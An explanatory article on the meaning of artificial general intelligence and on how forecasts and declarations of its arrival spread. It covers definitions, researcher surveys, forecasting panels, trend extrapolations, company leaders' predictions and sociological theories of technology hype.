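# How talk of artificial general intelligence spreads into public and financial discourse

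## What AGI means and what kinds of claim are made about it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches people across most cognitive tasks, though the term has never had one agreed meaning. Unlike a chess program or a spam filter, an AGI could do nearly any work that people do by thinking, including work it wasn't built for. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, two of the leading AI companies, both have AGI as a stated goal. Researchers, forecasters and the companies themselves often predict when it will arrive, and a few executives say it already has. Journalists, investors and governments repeat these claims to much larger audiences.

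### History of the term

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which warned that AGI and self-copying molecular factories could push rival powers of roughly equal strength into a sudden arms race. Gubrud used the term for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and reason with general knowledge. They did not have to be conscious or work like a brain. The test was whether they could replace people in running a mine or a factory, flying an aircraft or planning a battle.

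Few people noticed the phrase, and a second group arrived at it independently. Around 2002 Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about machines with broad, human-level abilities and thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial. Goertzel recounts in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that Shane Legg, a former employee, suggested "artificial general intelligence" by email. The older label "strong AI" had two drawbacks. Its opposite, "weak AI", sounded like an insult to systems such as the chess computer Deep Blue, and the philosopher John Searle had already used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether machines have minds. Goertzel also liked the echo of the "g factor", the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure, though he conceded that no real intelligence is totally general. He learned of Gubrud's paper a few years later.

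At first, only a small group on the edge of the field used the term. Legg took it into industry as a co-founder of DeepMind, the London company that Google later bought. In August 2010, another co-founder, Demis Hassabis, gave a talk in San Francisco on ways of building AGI. A profile reprinted by SPE, the petroleum engineers' society, describes him stalling before saying the letters aloud. OpenAI included the term in its Charter in April 2018. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) quoted the Charter's definition, which is based on work, but its headline referred to machines "with real intelligence".

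### Four definitions and one imagined system

In its Charter, OpenAI uses the term for "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, a system must do better than people across a wide range of work without close supervision, regardless of how it thinks. The definition doesn't specify whether "most" refers to jobs, tasks or wages, or whether physical labour counts. OpenAI has not kept to this wording. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* defines AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", a definition that doesn't mention work, and heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes a new statement of principles that gives AGI less weight than the Charter did.

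A leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft used a blunter test, which was whether a system could generate $100 billion in profit. Hanna and Bender (2025) see this as typical. In *The Myth of AGI*, they call AGI a vague term whose definitions mostly suit the financial interests of the people trying to build it. This criticism fits the profit test well, but it fits the most detailed definition available less well, because that definition's 33 co-authors include Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the AI companies, as well as Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google.

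*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities at least equal those of a well-educated adult in both range and skill. To make this measurable, the paper uses Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists based on about a century of test results. Ten broad abilities from the theory each count for 10% of a total score: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and its GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both scored zero on storing long-term memories because neither could keep learning from experience.

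Adding up the marks lets strength in one ability make up for the lack of another. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead for this reason, and *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) builds the objection into the arithmetic. It replaces the plain average with a family of averages that depend on an exponent p. If s₁ to s₁₀ are the marks for the ten abilities, each between 0 and 1, the score is

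((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average, which gives GPT-5 its 57%. Lowering p makes weak abilities count for more. GPT-5's score falls to about 49% at p = ½ and approaches zero as p does, because one of its ten marks is zero. GPT-5's measured closeness to AGI therefore depended partly on the choice of formula.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The idea is older than the term AGI. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good, quoted by Gizmodo, described a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good reasoned that since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better ones. People now often confuse superintelligence with AGI. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), separates them by comparing a pocket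 calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models (systems trained on text to predict the next word), which were general but barely articulate. Google DeepMind researchers, including Legg, had made the same distinction in their 2023 framework "Levels of AGI", which *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises as separating breadth from depth. A US executive order of September 2026 blurred the word further by telling federal agencies to call AI of every kind "Super Intelligence".

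"Transformative AI" is defined by its effects and means AI that changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did, regardless of how it performs on tests of ability.

An imagined system shows how far these definitions diverge. Suppose it keeps companies' accounts, writes their software, drafts their contracts, answers their customers and steers their warehouse robots. It does all this unsupervised and better than the staff did, and these jobs account for 60% of all wages. It matches a well-educated adult in every ability except that it cannot store lasting memories, so it begins each task by reading files from earlier tasks.

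| Term | What the system must do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AGI, in OpenAI's Charter | Outperform people at most economically valuable work | Passes |
| AGI, in Hendrycks and colleagues | Match a well-educated adult in all ten abilities | Fails, with 90% |
| Superintelligence | Far exceed the best people at nearly all cognitive tasks | Fails |
| Transformative AI | Change the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution | Depends on how many companies use it |

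Hendrycks and colleagues discuss this profile, 90% overall but zero for memory storage, and describe it as a form of "amnesia" that would severely limit the system. They regard long working notes as a workaround that hides the gap. An employer might not care about the gap if the accounts were finished on time. The verdicts can also be reversed. A machine with the mind of a capable generalist but no professional training would score 100%, and could still do worse than surgeons, engineers and electricians at most paid work.

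### What AI could do by December 2026

Real systems were also uneven, though far more capable than in 2025. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. On ARC-AGI-3, which places a system in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% with the testers' standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. It needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists weaker results alongside these: 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of complex professional tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which resembles office work. Within days of Astra's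 release, OpenAI proposed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger, unreleased model had generated the proof, and OpenAI used Astra to formalise and verify it. Astra's weak point was reliability. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), it could work alone on tasks of about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but only on tasks of about 70 minutes at 80%. These figures date from September, so AI could do at least this much by December.

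### Four kinds of claim

Statements about AGI fall into four kinds: definitions, forecasts with dates, scenarios, and declarations that AGI has arrived. Each kind requires different evidence to disprove.

No observation can refute a definition, but a definition can still classify clear cases wrongly. Hendrycks and colleagues object to the profit test because the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent. Their own definition may have a different flaw, because it assumes that categories of human ability also suit machines. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president whom Musser interviewed, points out that people with brain damage can lose language and still do mathematics, whereas language models show no clean separation between language and reasoning. If more research confirms this, the definition's ten abilities may be the wrong categories for machines.

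A dated forecast states what AI will be able to do and by when, and a careful forecaster adds a probability. In early September 2026 Elon Musk predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would be able to do all digital work by itself, meaning every task that does not involve physically changing the world. One digital job that AI still cannot do in January 2028 would prove him wrong. Forecasts with probabilities are harder to prove wrong. Someone whose median year for AGI is 2030 thinks there is a 50% chance that it will arrive by then, and so a 50% chance that it will not. A fair test requires a record of many forecasts. One common measure, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If AGI fails to arrive by the date, a forecaster who gave it 80% receives a penalty of 0.64 and one who gave it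 30% receives 0.09. A commitment can also depend on a forecast. OpenAI promised in its Charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to AGI first, and gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical condition for doing so.

Scenarios are detailed stories about a possible future, and their writers do not necessarily expect them to come true. Adding detail makes a story more vivid but less probable. Ten steps in a row, each 80% likely once the one before has happened, have about an 11% chance of all happening. A missed date or a wrong detail is therefore weak evidence against a scenario. Stronger evidence concerns its mechanism, the reason why one step should lead to the next. For example, nobody has built the molecular factories in Gubrud's 1997 paper, but Gubrud also argued that automated industry and weapons could produce the same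 arms race without them, so their absence does not refute the central argument. Evidence that rival states with automated arms industries felt no pressure to build up first would weaken it.

Declarations that AGI has arrived are hard to check without an agreed test, even though they are about the present. At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" and said in an interview, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society, the research association that runs the field's annual conference, found that neither man had given a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no generally accepted test exists. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads Brockman's words as a claim about history, which people can confirm only by looking back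 and which no test score from 2026 could refute.

Once a speaker defines AGI, others can dispute the claim, and much of the dispute is about how high to set the standard. Agüera y Arcas, who counts only generality, holds that AGI arrived years ago with the first language models able to do things nobody had trained them to do. Joscha Bach, another researcher whom Musser interviewed, replies that a truly intelligent system would learn from far less material than the entire internet. Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and said that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accepts that AGI has arrived by a low standard, but objects that several of the ten tasks call for something closer to superintelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) shows that when the standard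 is fixed in advance as matching a well-educated adult across the whole range of abilities, the systems of 2025 do not meet it.

According to Huxiu's *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026), the contract that OpenAI and Microsoft revised in October 2025 let OpenAI announce AGI but required an independent panel of experts to confirm it. Confirmation would have ended OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft. In April 2026 the companies replaced this trigger with fixed dates, so the contract no longer gave anyone a reason to check an announcement. When a reporter asked in September whether OpenAI was formally announcing AGI, Brockman said the word no longer had any connection with the Microsoft agreement and was now more of a guiding idea.

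### Where the claims travel

All four kinds of claim pass through research, news, finance, government and public opinion, often several at once. On January 21, 2025, Masayoshi Son, the head of the investment group SoftBank, stood beside President Trump at a press conference about Stargate, a plan to build AI infrastructure, and said that AGI was coming "very, very soon". Son was an investor making a forecast to reporters at a government event, about a project that needed a great deal of money. The prediction was short enough for a headline, but a researcher could not have scored it because Son gave neither a year nor a definition of AGI.

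## Where forecasts of AGI come from

Most of the AGI dates that reach the public come from the heads of AI companies, surveys of AI researchers, extrapolations of measured trends, or panels and websites that collect forecasts. Their forecasts since 2023 range from 2026 to 2116. Much of that spread comes from differences in how the questions are worded, though forecasters also disagree.

### Surveys of AI researchers

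In autumn 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The figures in their paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), are now old, but they clearly show how a question's wording can change the date people forecast. Some respondents forecast when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another 774 forecast when every occupation would be "fully automatable", meaning that machines could do it better and more cheaply than people.

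An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task could also do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks. The combined answers in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* went the other way:

| Milestone | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Machines better at every task | 2027 | 2047 |
| Every occupation automatable | 2037 | 2116 |

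*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the first survey in the series, found a gap similar to the 69-year one. Its 352 respondents put a 50% chance on AI being able to do all tasks within 45 years, but on the automation of all occupations only within 122. The questions leading up to the one about all occupations may explain part of the difference. Respondents first dated the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and in 2023 they also had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. People who have just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than people thinking about tasks in general. Neither date is clearly the one researchers believe, and journalists who quote only one can make the forecast look decades earlier or later.

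AI Impacts accepts in its *FAQ* on the survey that answers depend on framing, so it keeps every framing and repeats the questions almost word for word. This makes the changes between surveys more informative than the dates. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for all tasks moved 13 years earlier, and the date for all occupations 48 years earlier.

AI Impacts ran a later wave in December 2024, with over 1,000 researchers. *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the median respondent expected AI to solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a $1 million prize, in about 2054. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came in September 2026, 28 years early, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. This is an extreme case, because mathematics surprised forecasters more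 than most fields did, but it shows that publishing AI research does not make someone good at predicting AI progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the researchers questioned in a newer survey wanted to slow or stop frontier AI development. People with very different timelines can share that view, since it is about risk.

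### Whether current methods will work

Many people who doubt that AGI is near cite a survey in a March 2025 report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. The survey had no question about when AGI would arrive, but 76% of the 475 respondents, most of them academics, thought that scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce it.

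The 76% would include someone who expects a new method to produce AGI in 2032, but not someone who thinks current methods will get there in 2070. The survey therefore measured confidence in current methods, and turning that into a timeline requires assuming how long it would take to find a replacement.

The events of 2026 only partly answer the question about method. Todd names four things that drove progress: training on more text and other data, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), letting models compute for longer before they answer, and software that lets them act as agents. All four were in use by March 2025 and kept producing gains, so researchers who expected them to stall soon were wrong. Those who meant only that larger language models would not be enough by themselves have a stronger case, because the other three accounted for much of the progress. They can also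 point to the weaknesses that remained, such as unreliability on long tasks. But the new proofs count against the idea that current methods cannot produce original work, which was a common reason for doubting them.

### Forecasting panels and websites

Panels try to improve on one-off surveys by asking the same people repeatedly and checking their answers against events. The Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since June 2025. Its members include computer scientists, people in the AI industry, policy researchers and economists. Superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments, answer the same questions. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first surveys and wrote out their reasons.

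The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of AGI that a panel of experts and superforecasters made in April and May 2026 under a demanding definition. The system must be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90% of that occupation's useful non-physical tasks. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the expert forecast had a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

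The experts' answers imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, because their 50% chance for that year is conditional on a first step to which they gave an 80% chance. The same calculation gives a 20% chance by 2039. An overall chance of 50% requires a conditional chance of 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5), which falls halfway between the 50% year and the 75% year, or about 2057. The headline "Experts expect AGI by 2050" would therefore be about seven years too early, though this estimate is rough because a panel's medians on separate questions need not fit together like one person's beliefs.

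The panel also forecast its own future agreement, which is not quite the same as forecasting AI. In an earlier question about scenarios for 2030, panelists estimated what share of the panel would later pick each scenario as the best match, and the Forecasting Research Institute mistakenly reported these shares as probabilities. A forecaster who was certain that 70% of the panel would pick moderate progress and 30% rapid progress would give rapid progress almost no chance of winning the vote, yet the report would have shown its probability as 30%. After critics explained the error, the institute corrected its report and *Introducing LEAP*, the post that presented the panel.

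LEAP's short-term forecasts have tended to underestimate the pace of AI progress. In spring 2026, its experts' median forecast was that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey had closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model was measured at 3.1 hours. The experts also gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The panel's view of AI's importance had changed only slightly since 2025. Among experts who answered both times, the average expected level for 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale of how much a technology changes society.

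Metaculus, a public forecasting website, combines predictions from anyone who registers. Its main AGI question requires a single system that can pass a two-hour conversational test with expert judges, answer exam questions across many subjects, write computer programs and physically assemble a complicated model car. Early in 2025, the site's median forecast was about 2031. LEAP's definition excludes physical work but requires excellence in every office profession, which Metaculus does not require. A delay in robotics could therefore postpone AGI on Metaculus without affecting LEAP's date.

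Smaller groups can change their forecasts faster. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) reported in November that Sentinel, a team of forecasters that watches for global catastrophes, had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Superhuman AI is a higher bar than AGI on most definitions, so wording cannot explain why Sentinel's date is about two decades earlier than the LEAP experts' date for AGI. Timing may explain part of the gap, since LEAP's panelists answered before the Navier–Stokes proof and before new evidence in November that AI was speeding up AI research.

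### Extrapolating measured trends

Some forecasters measure what AI can do, draw a line through the results and extend it. The line they use most comes from METR, a non-profit that tests how well AI systems work on their own. METR's researchers introduced the "time horizon" in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and then ran AI models on the same tasks. For each model they fitted a curve that relates the chance of success to the time a person needs:

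P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b·log₂(h/t)))

Here t is how long the task takes a person, and b sets how quickly the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. If h is 10 hours and b is 0.6, the model should succeed at half of the tasks that take a person 10 hours and 80% of those that take two. A model with a time horizon of a full working day can therefore still be unreliable on tasks that take a person a morning.

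The horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long an AI can run, and models usually finish much sooner than people do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives several reasons why an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could do everyone's job. The human times come from people new to the project, who are slower than experienced staff. The tasks have clear instructions and answers that software can check, while most jobs involve other people and vaguer goals. Horizons in other fields also grow exponentially, but from very different starting points. Since May 2026, METR has also warned that its task set cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, because the models have become too capable for it.

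The choice of trend matters as much as the measurement. METR found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. After METR revised its tasks in January 2026, a forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, put the doubling time for recent models at about three and a half months. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes, which would have to double six and a half times to reach a month of human work, about 167 hours. That would happen in early 2029 if horizons doubled every seven months, and in early 2027 if they doubled every three and a half. The post adds that the faster trend could be an artefact, because the tasks are in coding, a skill that AI companies have worked especially hard to improve.

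Even a correct extrapolation gives only the date when AI could complete a month-long software task, and a forecaster must still argue that this amounts to AGI. Many reason that if AI can do the work of the people who build it, progress could become faster than the old trend predicts. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tested whether this acceleration had begun. Over 11 weeks, a small team studied Anthropic's data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. More computing power did not explain the change, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

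The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders can check only the weaker part of the argument.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows how a doubling in the pace of AI progress could lead to very short timelines. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Companies improve models by training them with more computing power and by finding better methods. If each accounted for half of past progress, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace, since ½ + 3 × ½ = 2. Finding better methods requires both researchers' work and computing power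 for experiments. Cotra assumes that these matter equally, so tripling the pace without more experiments takes nine times as much research work. After allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up and for new ideas getting harder to find, Cotra estimates that it takes roughly ten times as much, close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report. If better models then accelerate research further, a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

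The conclusion depends heavily on the first number. With METR's lowest estimate, 1.1, the same reasoning implies that methods would improve 1.2 times as fast and researchers would work about 1.4 times as fast, which would be useful but not revolutionary. The conclusion also assumes that nothing else holds research back. METR found no obvious bottleneck for the next year, but Anthropic removed that analysis from the public version. The assessment is good evidence that AI is speeding up its own development at one company, but much weaker evidence for any particular date.

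### Predictions by company leaders

The heads of AI companies reach far larger audiences than any panel. The statements below come from Sam Altman of OpenAI, in his essays *Reflections* and *The Gentle Singularity*; Dario Amodei of Anthropic, in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* and at the Council on Foreign Relations; Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, at a press briefing; and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, at a public talk. Some of the verdicts come from *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) by AI Forecast Ledger, an unsigned website that grades well-known predictions.

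| Speaker and date | Prediction | Due | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, January 2025 | "in 2025, we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" | End of 2025 | Missed, according to AI Forecast Ledger |
| Altman, June 2025 | "2026 will likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights" | End of 2026 | Correct: AI solved open problems in mathematics |
| Amodei, October 2024 | Powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" | No deadline | Cannot fail, because "could" allows any later date |
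| Amodei, March 2025 | AI "writing 90 percent of the code" in "three to six months" | September 2025 | Missed, according to AI Forecast Ledger |
| Hassabis, March 2025 | Abilities leading towards AGI will emerge "over the next five to 10 years" | 2030 to 2035 | Not yet due |
| LeCun, October 2024 | Human-level AI will take "several years if not a decade" | About 2034 | Not yet due |

None of the four gave a firm date for AGI that has passed. Elon Musk came close when he predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, which the Ledger also marks as missed. By September 2026, the Ledger had settled five predictions from various people and counted one as correct, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Five predictions are a small sample, and the site chooses the "loudest" ones, which are probably bolder than average.

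Todd reached a more favourable conclusion in October 2026 by measuring how late events were. Todd found that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months tended to happen within six to 18 months. Nearly everyone else had been too pessimistic, and superforecasters were among the worst. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd, a LEAP panelist who had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, also scored personal forecasts. In one, Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

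Other checks point in a similar direction, though less strongly. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for 2025 was mostly accurate on tests related to AI research and too low on one cybersecurity test. Half of those forecasters expected AI to be better than people at every task by 2030, so people with short timelines did well without being too optimistic. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimates that progress reached only about 65% to 75% of the pace in the scenario *AI 2027*, which both men helped write. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. The quick progress was in what AI could do, so it gives little support to leaders who predict upheaval across the economy.

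Leaders have a reason to name early dates, since a company close to AGI can attract investors, staff and customers more easily. The Economist, in an article quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), suggested that some of the grandest claims come "with at least one eye on marketing". The dates fit this suspicion. Hassabis, whose laboratory belongs to Google and does not have to raise its own money, gave a later date than Amodei, whose company had to. But interests can also favour scepticism. LeCun, who has long argued that scaling up language models will not lead to human-level AI, left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that uses a different method.

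Leaders can also see models that the public cannot. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI), Mowshowitz (2026) notes that someone looking only at released models could reasonably conclude that progress had not sped up, apart from one jump, but that the acceleration becomes clear once Anthropic's internal models are added. Mowshowitz adds that people inside the companies had been saying this for some time and outsiders dismissed it. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

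METR's assessment offers a rare way to separate the effect of access from that of financial interest, because its staff saw much of the same private data but had no shares to sell. Their conclusions were closer to the insiders' than to Greenblatt's. METR thought Anthropic had been too cautious on one point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, which Anthropic's report had not concluded. A company that exaggerated its progress at every opportunity would not have needed that correction. Leaders' claims about what their next models will be able to do therefore deserve more weight than their incentives suggest, with some months added to the date. Their dates for AGI deserve less weight, because seeing an unreleased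 model does not show how quickly the remaining problems will be solved.

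## Why claims about AGI spread: the main explanations

Predictions by company leaders spread much further than the medians of forecasting panels, although the panels explain their methods and the leaders rarely do. Careful forecasting therefore doesn't explain why a claim spreads. Scholars and journalists have proposed four other causes: promises that bind the people who make them, promises too vague to be proved wrong, stories that pass between people like a disease, and the interests of those who gain from the claims. The fifth and simplest explanation is that people talk about AGI more because AI has improved. Several of these explanations can be true at once, so the differences between their predictions matter most.

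### Promises that create obligations

The sociology of expectations studies how shared beliefs about a future technology shape funding, research and policy. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) introduced the field in a journal editorial, *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, but its central mechanism is older. Van Lente (1993) argued in *Promising technology* that promises turn into requirements, and illustrated this with the worldwide race for high-definition television. A promise attracts funders and allies who expect results, so the promiser has to deliver what was only a possibility. That takes more money, which the promiser raises by making a new promise.

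OpenAI's history fits this cycle. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) traces the money that followed the company's promise to build AGI: a $10 billion partnership with Microsoft in January 2023, then a funding round of up to $40 billion in April 2025, the largest that any private technology start-up had raised. *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time* (Heaven, 2025), an article for MIT Technology Review, describes how commitments grew that autumn. Nvidia agreed to a partnership worth up to $100 billion that would supply at least 10 gigawatts of computing capacity, and AMD, another chipmaker, agreed to supply six gigawatts more. Earlier promises had made this spending possible, and Sam Altman helped to justify it with a new one. While promoting the Nvidia deal on television, he said that without so many data centres people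 would have to choose between a cure for cancer and free education.

The cycle doesn't require anyone to lie, and stopping becomes harder with each turn. The theory predicts that promises will grow as commitments do, and that after a disappointment people will revise a promise before they abandon it.

The theory can't be used as a test for hype, because technologies that succeed can go through the same cycle as those that fail. In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) studied xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs and tissue into people, which had once raised great hopes and then met one obstacle after another. Researchers close to biotechnology concluded that stem cells would probably disappoint too, while others thought stem cells were different. Brown and Michael also warn against a circular argument, in which people call a technology young because hopes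 for it are high and then explain the hopes by its youth. The same mistake is easy to make with AGI, because people can't tell from loud promises whether the technology is about to disappoint.

### Certainty at a distance

A promise also needs people who believe it. MacKenzie (1990), in *Inventing Accuracy*, a history of nuclear missile guidance, described the "certainty trough". As Brown and Michael explain it, the people who make a technology are uncertain because they see experiments go wrong, and outsiders who object to it or back a rival are uncertain too. People who use the technology but don't make it are in between, and they doubt it least, so a graph of uncertainty against distance from the laboratory dips in the middle.

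Masayoshi Son, who had committed SoftBank's money to AI without building it, fits the trough well. His prediction of "very, very soon" was far more confident than the forecasts of AI researchers, which ranged over decades. Employees of AI companies are harder to place on the curve. Brown and Michael found that scientists who were cautious about their research made confident claims when they wanted investment, so one person could occupy two points on it. Similarly, an AI researcher who owns shares in their company may tell reporters something different from what they think at work.

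METR's assessment of Anthropic is a more serious difficulty for the trough, because independent evaluators who saw the company's private data came close to the insiders' view. Their finding still fits if the trough describes how confident people are, not how optimistic they are. METR gave a wide range for the speed-up, while someone further away might repeat only "twice as fast". But the trough is a poor guide to who is right, since the outsiders' doubts in this case came partly from not having seen the models.

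### Promises too distant to check

Belsunces Gonçalves argues that AGI is a case of "deep hype", which promises to transform civilisation at some undefined time. Such a promise is nearly impossible to check, so it keeps attracting attention and investment. Ordinary hype concerns a product that people can soon try, so it often ends in disappointment. Deep hype depends on uncertainty, of which Belsunces Gonçalves identifies nine kinds. Four concern AGI itself: what it is, what people would use it for, when it will arrive and how it would make money. The other five concern its consequences for government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics. When an old promise stops convincing people, promoters can draw on any of these uncertainties to make a new one. Insulin has a narrow purpose, so a failure would have been much harder to explain away.

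This explanation fits some claims well. Demis Hassabis has said that AGI could cure terrible diseases, find new sources of energy and help people "colonize the galaxy". No result from this decade could disprove the claim about the galaxy.

Dates fit the theory less well, and several of those that fit worst are in Belsunces Gonçalves's own paper. It cites Dario Amodei's "as early as 2026", Shane Legg's 2011 estimate of a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, and Hassabis's 2025 statement that AGI would begin to happen in 2030. These times are defined, although some are hedged. Altman's September 2024 estimate that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away is looser, since two thousand days from then ends in early 2030 and five thousand in mid-2038. But Elon Musk's predictions for the end of 2025 and the end of 2027 are not hedged, and the first has already failed.

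In Belsunces Gonçalves's account of "deep hype", promoters present AGI as both near and distant, near enough to need money now and distant enough that they escape blame. But if near and far dates both count as deep hype, no set of dates could be evidence against the account. A better test is whether failure hurts the promoters. OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many enthusiasts in summer 2025, yet the company's valuation rose from $300 billion in April to about $500 billion by October. Deep hype predicts this, but so does the more ordinary explanation that investors were paying for ChatGPT's sales.

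The theory also assumes part of what it is meant to show. Belsunces Gonçalves classes AGI as a fiction "precisely because it is not technically feasible", but believers and sceptics disagree mainly about whether it is feasible. Belsunces Gonçalves also says that AGI has no clear path to profit. That claim was easier to defend before the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew quickly in 2026, although the money came from systems that are not AGI under most definitions.

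### The comparison with conspiracy theories

In MIT Technology Review, Heaven extends the idea of an uncheckable promise by comparing belief in AGI to a conspiracy theory. Heaven names three ingredients of such theories: a scheme flexible enough to survive failed predictions, a better future that depends on uncovering hidden truths, and a hope of salvation from the horrors of this world. AGI's shifting definition supplies the flexibility. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay "Situational Awareness" divides people into those who see what is coming and those who do not. Company leaders promise an end to disease and scarcity.

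Heaven's main evidence about flexibility is that believers reacted to GPT-5 by postponing their predicted dates for AGI, rather than concluding that AGI was unattainable or that language models were the wrong route to it. Jeremy Cohen, a researcher whom Heaven interviewed, had studied People Unlimited, an Arizona group whose members believed they were immortal. When members died, the others decided that the dead must have done something wrong.

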